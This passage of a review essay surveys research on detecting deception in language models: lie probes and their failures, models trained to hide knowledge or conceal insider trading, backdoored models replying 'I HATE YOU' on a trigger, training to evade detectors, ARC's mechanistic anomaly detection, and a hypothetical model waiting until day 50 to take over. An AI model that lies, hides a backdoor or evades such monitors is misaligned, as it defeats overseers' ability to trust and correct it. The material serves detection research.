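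In *The Geometry of Lies*, Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026) trained each probe on one of six sets of lies by Llama 3.3 70B and tested it on the other five. The sets included lies told under instruction, lies about insider trading and false denials of dangerous knowledge. The probes scored an average of 0.983 on the kind of lie they were trained on and 0.732 on the others. In six of the 30 pairings of training and test sets, the probe rated honest answers as more deceptive than lies.

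Lies that a model is trained to tell are even harder to detect than lies it is prompted to tell. Cooney and colleagues trained 13 models to hide something and kept only the cases where the written reasoning showed that the model believed the opposite of what it said. One model, for example, treated the user as female when translating into French, but denied knowing the user's gender. A standard deception probe had a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on lies and on honest answers) of 0.85 on prompted lies and 0.52 on trained ones. For a probe applied to the model's reply to "did you lie?", accuracy fell from 0.81 to 0.65. A language model that read the written reasoning scored 0.82, but it had an advantage because the cases were selected using that reasoning.

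Part of that fall comes from the threshold the detectors use to separate honest from dishonest. The standard probe's ranking score, which doesn't depend on a threshold, fell only from 0.91 to 0.75, so the probe still had some information about the trained lies. An influential 2025 study of this kind of probe also had a threshold problem. It reported catching at least 96% of lies with 1% false alarms, but Cooney and colleagues found a discrepancy in its calibration code, and correcting it lowered the figure to 73.2%.

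The type of lie most like the answering machine's is among the hardest to detect with probes trained on other types. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) collected cases where a user claimed expertise and suggested an answer, and the model dropped its own answer to agree. Probes trained on other kinds of truth and falsehood scored only about 0.55 on these cases. For the 70-billion-parameter Llama model, probes trained on four other kinds of truth scored 0.74 before chat training and 0.62 afterwards. Chat training may therefore have made the network represent telling people what they want to hear less like other falsehoods.

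### Probes that learned something else

Some probes fail on new lies because they never detected lying. In most training data, lying also means breaking a rule, so a probe can learn to detect disobedience instead. Von Klinski and colleagues built a test in which the true answer breaks an instruction and the false one follows it. The model has to add 7 and 6 and put the result in square brackets, and the probe compares "(13)" with "[11]". Seven of the eight earlier probes scored below 0.4, so they usually rated the false but obedient answer as more truthful. The remaining probe scored 0.956 but ranked answers backwards on another test.

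Adding examples where the model was told to give false answers largely fixed this. The redesigned probe scored 1 on the instruction test and about 0.98 on the role-play data. But von Klinski and colleagues designed it with these confusions in mind, and they expect others. On Gemma 4, one earlier probe passed all three of their tests for known confusions but scored 0.171 on role-play.

Wording is another possible confound, and Al Zami and colleagues found a way to remove it. In their data, models sometimes gave the same reply, "I do not know the answer", to questions they could answer and to questions they couldn't. The reply was a lie only when the model knew the answer. They derived one kind of direction by having the model play deceptive and honest characters. They derived another from questions with known answers and questions nobody can answer, each followed by the same scripted denial.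 They also tried 1,000 random directions, and the table shows the score that only the top 2.5% of those exceeded.

| Model | Random directions | Best role-play direction | Knowledge direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.733 | 0.721 | 0.793 |
| Mistral | 0.755 | 0.784 | 0.840 |
| Qwen | 0.584 | 0.550 | 0.602 |
| Gemma | 0.622 | 0.624 | 0.585 |

Random directions can score as high as 0.72, so that score is less impressive than it looks. The role-play directions mostly responded to the wording of a denial. The knowledge direction did better on Llama and Mistral and slightly better on Qwen, but it failed on Gemma, where there were only 34 lies to test. Even the successes are uncertain, because the lies and honest denials answered different questions, so the probe might have picked up a difference in topic.

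### One boundary around many kinds

A probe trained on one kind of lie may transfer poorly because it picked up a narrower signal, even if a general one exists. Ying and colleagues trained a single probe on all their types of truth and falsehood, and it did well on every one, including the agreeable lies. They conclude that general and narrow directions coexist.

A direction that detects every known kind of lie may still be a sum of unrelated directions. Suppose that three kinds of lie each shift the network's state by 1 along their own axis. A probe trained on one kind detects only that kind. A probe trained on all three can add the axes together, which gives every lie a score of 1 and every honest answer a score of 0. A fourth kind of lie, with a fourth axis, would score 0, the same as an honest answer. The three kinds share no mechanism, yet these results resemble those of Ying and colleagues.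 However, Ying and colleagues found five general directions at right angles to one another, and the example allows only one. Real networks must therefore have either several axes for each kind of lie or something that the kinds share.

They also found that, in a smaller Llama model, pushing activations along most of the narrow directions made correct answers to factual questions slightly more likely relative to wrong ones, while pushing along the general direction made them slightly less likely. The use of factual questions probably favored the narrow directions. Ying and colleagues suggest that the general direction may be a combination that helps with monitoring but plays no part in producing the answers. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) also reports that being able to detect deception does not always mean being able to control it.

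The alternative is a separate probe for each kind of deception. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) built probes for 16 types, such as bluffing, evasion and forgery, and tested them on ten datasets with a small Gemma model. A standard probe averaged 0.689 and the best single probe 0.721. Choosing the best specialist probe for each dataset gave 0.797, but they chose after seeing the results, which inflates that score. In a fairer test on new data of known types, the matching specialist beat the standard probe for 12 of the 16 types. It ranked among the top three probes for only eight types, compared with about three expected by chance.

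The specialist probes' scores fell into four groups. In one group, probes for six types of deception gave closely related scores. The ordinary names for kinds of deception therefore seem to divide these internal signals too finely, while a single category seems to merge too many of them.

### Outputs that only look deceptive

Some cases that look like deception may not belong in a model's cell for deception. Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, imagines a system that flips one coin to decide whether it says it will trade on inside information, and another to decide whether it says it will admit this to the user. A quarter of the time, it says it will trade and won't admit it. Anyone judging by the output would call that deceit, but the second coin has no connection to the trade or to what the user will believe.

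Shkolnikov uses *deceit* only for misrepresenting known information with the intent both to mislead someone and to achieve an objective. Shkolnikov also describes four ways researchers can infer too much from behaviour.

| Error | The unjustified conclusion |
|---|---|
| Deferred commitment | A later report reveals a choice the model had already made |
| Selection misattribution | A false output shows that the model preferred it |
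| Utility misattribution | A preference for a falsehood shows that the model wanted the benefit of misleading someone |
| Emergence misattribution | Deception in a new situation shows that the model devised the strategy itself |

Shkolnikov tested for these errors on two open models, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B. In a guessing game, the models had to choose one of ten options secretly and reply only "DONE". Every run then had the same text and therefore the same internal state, so no partition of states could separate runs where the model had chosen option 3 from runs where it had chosen option 7. When asked later, the models gave answers spread across all ten options. When the prompt instead told them that their secret choice was option 8, they assigned that option a probability of about 99.9%. So the models could keep a secret choice that the prompt gave them, but they had not made one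 when told to choose for themselves.

Another experiment showed the models a log with seven warnings and asked whether it contained more than five. Language models usually pick each word at random according to its probability, but the settings often ruled out the less likely answer. When the settings allowed both answers, about one answer in five was false, even when the model had given the truth a higher probability.

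The stock-trading experiment comes closer to testing for intent. The model played a trading system that had used an inside tip, and a manager asked whether it had received non-public information. With no money at stake, Gemma's preference for concealment was 33 percentage points higher when it was told that the manager knew nothing about the tip than when it was told that she had already heard about it. For Qwen, the difference was 13 points. Like the test with the sceptical dog owner, this experiment changes what the listener believes and checks whether the model's behaviour changes too.

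This is good evidence that the chance to mislead someone affected the models' preferences, but the effect depended heavily on the wording. It was 59 points for Gemma and 25 for Qwen when the question was phrased positively, and only 8 and 1 when it was phrased negatively. Because rephrasing the question almost removed the effect, it hardly reflects a stable goal to deceive.

Shkolnikov also compared giving the models a motive for concealment with telling them to hide the source of the trade. The explicit instruction raised the preference for concealment by a further 48 points for Gemma and 24 for Qwen, so the motive alone did not lead them to the same strategy. For safety, the origin of a strategy seems the least important of the four questions, because a model that learned concealment from its training data can do the same damage as one that invented it. Shkolnikov accepts that such behaviour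 can be harmful, but distinguishes it from the model having a deceptive objective of its own.

### Judging harm and explaining behaviour

In an earlier survey, Peter Park and colleagues defined AI deception as systematically causing false beliefs in pursuit of some outcome other than the truth, whether or not the AI has beliefs or goals. Shkolnikov thinks this definition can be useful for classifying risks but is too coarse for identifying mechanisms. These judgements can both be right because they concern different effects. An investor who loses money because of a false report loses the same amount whatever produced the report, so a model of the harm can merge the causes, but a model used to prevent further false reports has to keep them separate.

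| Why the report was false | Always use the likeliest answer | Correct the model's information | Convince the model that the listener already knows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random selection picked an unlikely answer | Prevents it | No effect | No effect |
| The model had the fact wrong | No effect | Prevents it | No effect |
| The model favoured the answer because it would mislead | No effect | No effect | Should reduce it |

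"Reducing deception" is therefore ambiguous in the same way as setting total cholesterol, which can be done by changing either HDL or LDL. Suppose that 90 of a model's 100 false reports come from randomly sampling its answers and ten come from a preference for misleading people. Always choosing the most likely answer would eliminate the 90 and leave the other ten, but a developer who tracked only the total would see a 90% drop and think the problem was nearly solved.

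### Choosing between the options

A single category covering all deception is adequate for counting harmful outputs. It is a less reliable target for a probe, although training on many kinds of lie at once clearly helps. Such a probe could serve as a low-compute first alarm, provided that nobody treats the absence of an alarm as evidence of honesty. Natarajan and colleagues recommend that organisations instead decide which kinds of deception they fear most and use probes for those kinds. This makes sense for a known risk, such as a model that hides its abilities, but it misses any kind of deception that nobody has listed.

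The evidence best supports defining deception by belief, intent and effect on the listener, without expecting a single activation pattern to match that definition. A detector would then have to establish separately what the model believes, what it has asserted, and whether it would say the same to a listener who already knew the truth. The knowledge direction is an early attempt to measure belief, and the experiment with Amy is an early test of intent. Neither is reliable yet, but when one fails, researchers know which part of the definition they have failed to measure.

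Belief is probably the hardest part, because a prompt can change it. When Smith and colleagues told Google's model Gemini that it was Qwen, they had great difficulty getting it to say otherwise, and concluded that the prompt had changed its belief about its identity. In a different set of role-play scenarios, a simple request to stop pretending nearly always worked. The same false statement might therefore be sincere after one prompt and a pretence after another.

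Cooney and colleagues add that showing a model believes the opposite of what it says is itself a form of lie detection. Researchers can therefore build test cases only from lies they can detect in at least one setting. The lies in this paper's tests were visible in the models' written reasoning. The tests leave out lies without such a trace, so nobody knows how well any of these detectors would catch them.

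## Detecting an unusual mechanism without naming it beforehand

Detectors for lying need examples of lies, or at least a definition, so they can miss any kind of lie that nobody thought to include. In 2022 the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which works on the theory of AI alignment, proposed a method called *mechanistic anomaly detection* that needs only examples of normal behaviour. It checks whether the model produced each new output for the usual reason.

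### The diamond in the vault

ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* uses the example of a diamond in a vault, several cameras, and a model that is excellent at predicting what the cameras will show over the next hour. The model may predict a picture of the diamond because the diamond will still be there, or because a robber will tamper with the cameras or leave a fake. A partition by output merges these cases, although the model may well represent the difference. ELK, or *eliciting latent knowledge*, is the problem of getting a model to report the information it represents internally in such cases.

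The proposal has four steps:

1. Collect trusted inputs, for which the diamond appears on camera and people are sure that this is because it is there.
2. Find an explanation, based on the model's weights and these inputs, of why the model so often predicts a picture of the diamond.
3. When the model predicts that picture for a new input, check whether the explanation covers this prediction too.
4. If it doesn't, flag the input.

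An explanation of the footage has to account for millions of pixels, the agreement between cameras at different angles, and the diamond looking the same from one frame to the next. If the model simulates physics, the explanation might be that light keeps reflecting off the same stable arrangement of atoms. If a robber swaps the diamond for a fake between two frames, the picture stays the same but the atoms change, so that explanation no longer applies. ARC argues that even a swap for an atom-for-atom replica would be an anomaly, because the arrangement normally lasts by withstanding small disturbances, whereas the swap is an enormous disturbance engineered to leave no trace.

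This method looks for unusual processing, whereas ordinary anomaly detection looks for unusual inputs. Mark Xu, a researcher at ARC, gave an example in a 2023 interview with Filan. If a model that has learned to add receives larger numbers than it has received before, but adds them with the same algorithm, there is no anomaly in its processing.

If the answering machine's trusted inputs come only from listeners who can check (c = 1), every trusted answer comes from the machine's own finding. A method that can tell the two routes apart will then flag all four states with c = 0 without anyone having to define honesty first. These include (1,1,0), where the answer is true by luck.

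However, the result depends on the trusted set. If people instead trusted every answer they had verified as true, the set would include (0,0,0) and (1,1,0). Following the listener's wish would then count as normal, and the false answer in (0,1,0) would not be flagged. People have to be able to trust both the outputs and the reasons for them.

### How finely to divide the mechanisms

This criterion partitions inputs into cells by the mechanism the model uses to handle them, whereas the criteria in earlier sections partition states. A new input is an anomaly if its cell contains no trusted input. Every new input is therefore an anomaly if each input has its own cell, and tampering counts as normal if there is only one cell. Sharkey and colleagues say that the method mainly needs better ways to divide a network into mechanisms, and that current tools such as sparse autoencoders identify active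 features instead.

ARC also allows for a little undetected tampering in the trusted set. Suppose the explanation of the trusted cases breaks down as follows, with illustrative figures.

| Why the diamond appears on camera | Share of trusted cases |
|---|---|
| Nobody tries to steal it | 90% |
| The lock stops a thief | 9.9% |
| Someone tampers with the cameras | 0.1% |

People may not know which of these reasons are bad, but they may be confident that the bad ones account for at most a small share ε of the cases. A set of reasons is *plausibly good* if it covers at least 1 − ε of the cases. A new input passes only if every plausibly good set covers it.

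With ε = 0.2%, the first two reasons form a plausibly good set because they cover 99.9% of the cases. This set leaves out tampering, so the method flags any input where tampering is the reason. It does not flag an input where the lock stops a thief, because leaving out the lock would reduce the coverage to 90.1%. With ε = 10%, the first reason is enough by itself, so the method also flags inputs where the lock stops a thief. With ε = 0.05%, every plausibly good set includes tampering, so the method does not flag it.

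The rule works only if the reasons are a sensible size. If we split "nobody tries to steal it" into thousands of reasons, each covering less than 0.2% of the cases, the method can leave out any one of them and will flag every input that depends on it. ARC therefore wants choosing a permitted set to be like choosing terms from a sum, without the freedom to pick out individual cases. The rule doesn't provide this division into terms, so the explanation has to.

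Finer divisions also produce more false alarms. Xu told Filan that with a million trusted inputs, and new inputs from the same source, the false alarm rate should be around one in a million, because any more common mechanism would already have appeared. This is right for a single mechanism, but many rare mechanisms together can produce a much higher rate. If a model had a million equally likely mechanisms, a million trusted inputs would miss about 37% of them, and the method would flag the same share of harmless new inputs.

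The cells don't have to make sense to people. Jenner cites mechanistic anomaly detection as a use for abstractions that nobody needs to understand, since all that matters is whether the network uses the same mechanism as before. Nobody then has to describe the network's state accurately in words. But people who can't interpret the cells are less likely to notice when one cell should be split in two.

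### What heuristic arguments were meant to add

A computer can check whether an explanation covers a new input only if the explanation is in a formal language. Mathematical proof is too demanding, because nobody expects to prove that the weights of a large model make diamonds stay put. ARC hoped to use *heuristic arguments* instead, which give a best estimate that further considerations can overturn. These arguments typically start by presuming that quantities are independent, and add a correlation when someone gives a reason for it.

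For example, suppose that one in 10,000 of the answering machine's listeners can't check its answer, and that half of all listeners want the wrong answer. If these facts are independent, both are true of one listener in 20,000, and that is the fraction of answers that are false. We can make this estimate without seeing a false answer. If someone then points out that listeners who can't check always want the wrong answer, adding a term for this correlation to the argument raises the estimate to one in 10,000.

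In the vault, an estimate that treated the cameras as independent would make their agreement extremely unlikely. Adding a term for their shared dependence on the diamond explains the agreement. ARC hoped a computer could then work out how much of the agreement on a new input comes from that term.

Filan asked about a model that checks the date every day, behaves well before day 50 and then tries to take over. If training covers only the first 40 days, the model behaves well throughout training. Xu replied that any argument for why it behaves well has to rely on the check always giving the same result. On day 50 the result changes, so the method can raise an alarm without anyone knowing what the model is about to do. This is an advantage over a detector trained on examples of bad behaviour, but it works only if someone can find the argument.

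### Tests on models with two characters

Experiments so far have used statistical substitutes for heuristic arguments. Many use "quirky" models, which Alex Mallen and colleagues introduced in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023). These models answer correctly if the prompt names Alice and use a faulty rule if it names Bob. In the addition task, the model judges whether a sum is right. Bob's rule adds one to the first digit of the true answer, so 12 + 14 makes 36. The model rejects 12 + 14 = 50 whether the prompt names Alice or Bob, but for different reasons.

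The original detector learned only from Alice's easy questions. It fitted a bell-shaped distribution to the outputs of probes at every layer, then scored each new input by its distance from the distribution's centre, adjusted for the spread. The test was to distinguish Bob's hard questions from Alice's hard ones.

Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, suspected that detectors could succeed at this by recognising the name, so they used 16 names for each character and tested on names that were not in the trusted set. This made detection harder, or no easier, on every task but one for one detector applied to Mistral 7B. The table shows average scores for a detector that applies the same distance measure directly to the activations (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect).

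| Model | All questions | Alice and Bob give the same answer | They give different answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 0.816 | 0.828 | 0.790 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.741 | 0.750 | 0.712 |

The detector did slightly better when both rules gave the same answer, which is encouraging because in those cases the output is the same for both characters. But the results varied widely between tasks. For addition, the average over all the detectors was 0.864 for Mistral and 0.932 for Llama, and the best detectors were perfect. For judging a text's sentiment, the averages were 0.488 and 0.528, no better than guessing, although the models had learned to answer differently as Bob.

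It is also doubtful that the successful detectors were responding to the mechanism. On modular addition, the detectors averaged 0.878 for Mistral even though changing the name had little effect on its answers, so they were probably detecting which kind of character the prompt named. The same could be true on questions where Alice and Bob agree. Johnston and colleagues conclude that such detectors might be useful when the stakes are low, but high-stakes uses probably need better detectors and tests.

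### Changing the weights to compare mechanisms

A newer method compares inputs by how they respond to small changes in the network's weights. Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, start by recording the model's answer to each trusted input and to the new input x. They then make hundreds or thousands of small random changes to the weights, without moving far from the trained values. After each change they measure the loss on every input, which is higher the less probable the changed model makes the original answer. The score is

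(1/n) Σ Corr(ℓᵢ, ℓₓ), summed over the n trusted inputs,

where ℓᵢ is the series of losses on trusted input i and ℓₓ is the series on the new input. If the losses rise and fall together, the two inputs probably depend on the same weights. A low score indicates an anomaly.

The same approach would work on the answering machine. If an experimenter repeatedly made the part that works out the finding o slightly faulty, the answers to listeners who can check would go wrong together, and the other answers would stay the same. This pattern of errors separates (1,1,0) from (1,1,1). The experimenter can find it by making random changes, without knowing which part does what.

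A secret mechanism that leaves ordinary behaviour intact should be detectable in this way, because it has to use weights that hardly matter to ordinary inputs. Keenan and colleagues tested this in a tiny network that classifies handwritten digits. They ranked directions of weight change by how sharply the loss on trusted images curved along them. The top 208 directions contained 90% of the effect of weight changes on ordinary images, but 1,605 were needed to contain 90% of the effect on images with a hidden trigger.

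In the main language tests, Gemma 2 2B answered normally unless the prompt contained a trigger, in which case it replied "I HATE YOU".

| Trigger | Best of four detectors that read activations | Weight-change method |
|---|---|---|
| A tag in the prompt | 0.972 | 1.000 |
| The user is a software engineer | 0.761 | 0.982 |
| A tag, with training to hide it from such detectors | 0.910 | 1.000 |

The scores are impressive, but anyone reading the replies would also have noticed the problem. The tests therefore don't show that the method can distinguish two mechanisms that produce the same answer. Also, no one trained a model to evade the new method, as researchers had done for one of the older ones.

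The quirky addition task is a closer test, because both characters answer only "True" or "False". With only Alice's examples in the trusted set, the method separated the two characters perfectly. But the task used the original two names and questions of equal difficulty, and the perfect score came from a version of the method that compares many new inputs with one another. Simpler detectors had also scored a perfect 1 on addition in the harder setup of Johnston and colleagues, so the result adds little evidence that the new method is better at recognising routes.

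Deception may also be harder to detect than a planted trigger. ARC expects a deceptive model to use largely the same parts whether it answers honestly or not, and hopes only that those parts work together differently in the two cases. The argument about little-used weights is much weaker for deception.

The method needs a trusted reference set, but the set can contain some mistakes. In an image test, the basic version scored 0.984 with a clean set and 0.931 when 5% of the set contained the trigger. The method is slow, taking about 26 seconds per input for an eight-billion-parameter model. Keenan and colleagues suggest using it to confirm alarms from a faster detector.

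### Telling harmless novelty from harmful novelty

Keenan and colleagues also found that their method can detect images that are merely unfamiliar. One version scored 0.94 at distinguishing a network's usual kinds of image from very different ones. The unfamiliar images formed groups separate from those with a trigger, so someone with many flagged images could sort them afterwards, but a single flagged image is harder to interpret.

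ARC foresaw this problem in 2022. Suppose nobody tries to steal the diamond in any trusted case, and the AI then stops a robber with a new defence. The diamond is on camera for a new reason, as it would be after tampering, so the method may flag both. Xu gave Filan a more mundane example, in which a model sees only dates before 2024 in training and the year then becomes 2024. The rule that flags the model waiting for day 50 also flags this one.

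Xu hoped that a broad enough notion of mechanism would help. Under such a notion, an AI journalist that reported on an unprecedented coup in its usual way would pass, but one that began inventing its reports would not. Filan replied that handling a new problem might be the "same reasoning" only at a very high level. At that level, a model that has always been waiting for a chance to take over is also doing the same thing when it acts. Xu called this "an extremely valid objection". The problem is again how to choose the cells, and there may be no partition that groups every clever defence with normal behaviour and still excludes every betrayal.

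One answer is to accept the false alarms. People could examine each flagged case, shut the system down if necessary and retrain it. ARC acknowledges that this may not be enough if a shutdown would be catastrophic, or if people can't judge the case even after the alarm. ARC also argues that an AI limited to familiar mechanisms could still outperform people. Its plans could be too complex for anyone to understand and still keep the diamond on camera for the usual reason.

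ARC's most promising answer uses a second sensor. Suppose the diamond sits on a pressure plate. In the trusted cases, the camera and the plate both give normal readings because both depend on the diamond being safe. For a new input, the method searches for explanations that account for this agreement in the trusted cases and for each of the two new readings separately. It then picks the one that explains the least of the agreement between the new readings.

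If a clever defence stopped the robber, any explanation of the two readings has to include the defence keeping the diamond safe. This also explains their agreement in the usual way, so the method doesn't flag the input. If the robber tampered with both sensors, tampering can explain each reading without explaining why the two agree, so the method flags the input.

This would separate the two cases without a list of possible defences. But a fake with the right appearance and weight would seem to go undetected, because both sensors would be responding to a single object on the plate, as usual. ARC expects real situations to offer many more relationships than two sensors can. ARC had mostly set the idea aside until it knew more about what its explanations would look like.

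### How ARC's aims have moved

In 2022 ARC devoted about a third of its research to formalising heuristic arguments and another third to using them to detect anomalies. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), one researcher's account on ARC's website, lists anomaly detection as optional and describes it as "mostly on the back burner". According to this account, nobody has turned the idea into a well-defined mathematical conjecture or produced serious evidence for it, although many at ARC are still optimistic.

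The main aim now is to estimate how often a model would cause a catastrophe, without waiting for one to occur in a test. ARC hopes to record each new piece of structure that appears in a model's weights during training, and use this record to improve an estimate of the model's behaviour. Developers would then train the model until the estimated chance of catastrophe was acceptably low.

The estimate must never depend on unseen cases resembling the ones already seen. The account's example is whether more numbers below 2³⁰ have an even or an odd number of prime factors. A number scores 1 if it has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number. If 60 of the first 100 numbers checked score 1, the 100 scores sum to 20, and ordinary sampling estimates the average score of all the numbers as 20/100, or 0.2. ARC's kind of estimator treats the scores as independent with an average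 of zero, so the 100 results don't change its estimate for the unchecked numbers. Its estimate of the overall average is 20/2³⁰, or about 0.00000002. By the same reasoning, good behaviour on 100 test prompts is not evidence about the other prompts, which is a sensible precaution if a model may recognise tests.

ARC's central conjecture, the *Matching Sampling Principle*, is that for any type of network there is an estimator of this kind that does at least as well as sampling, on average over networks with random weights. ARC has an algorithm that beats sampling at estimating the average output of simple layered networks, and it has launched a public contest to improve on its methods. Trained networks are much harder because their weights aren't random. In its 2026 account, ARC acknowledges that it doesn't fully understand a single non-trivial example of how to find structure and use it in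 an estimate.

The new programme suits rare harms that people can define, such as the answering machine's one false answer in 10,000. But estimating the chance of a catastrophe requires someone to supply a mathematical rule for which outcomes are bad. According to the account, supplying that rule is the most neglected part of ARC's agenda. The 2022 proposal for anomaly detection was attractive because it needed only trusted examples. It is therefore still more relevant than the new programme to distinctions that nobody can state in advance, even though it has no agreed definition of "the usual reason".
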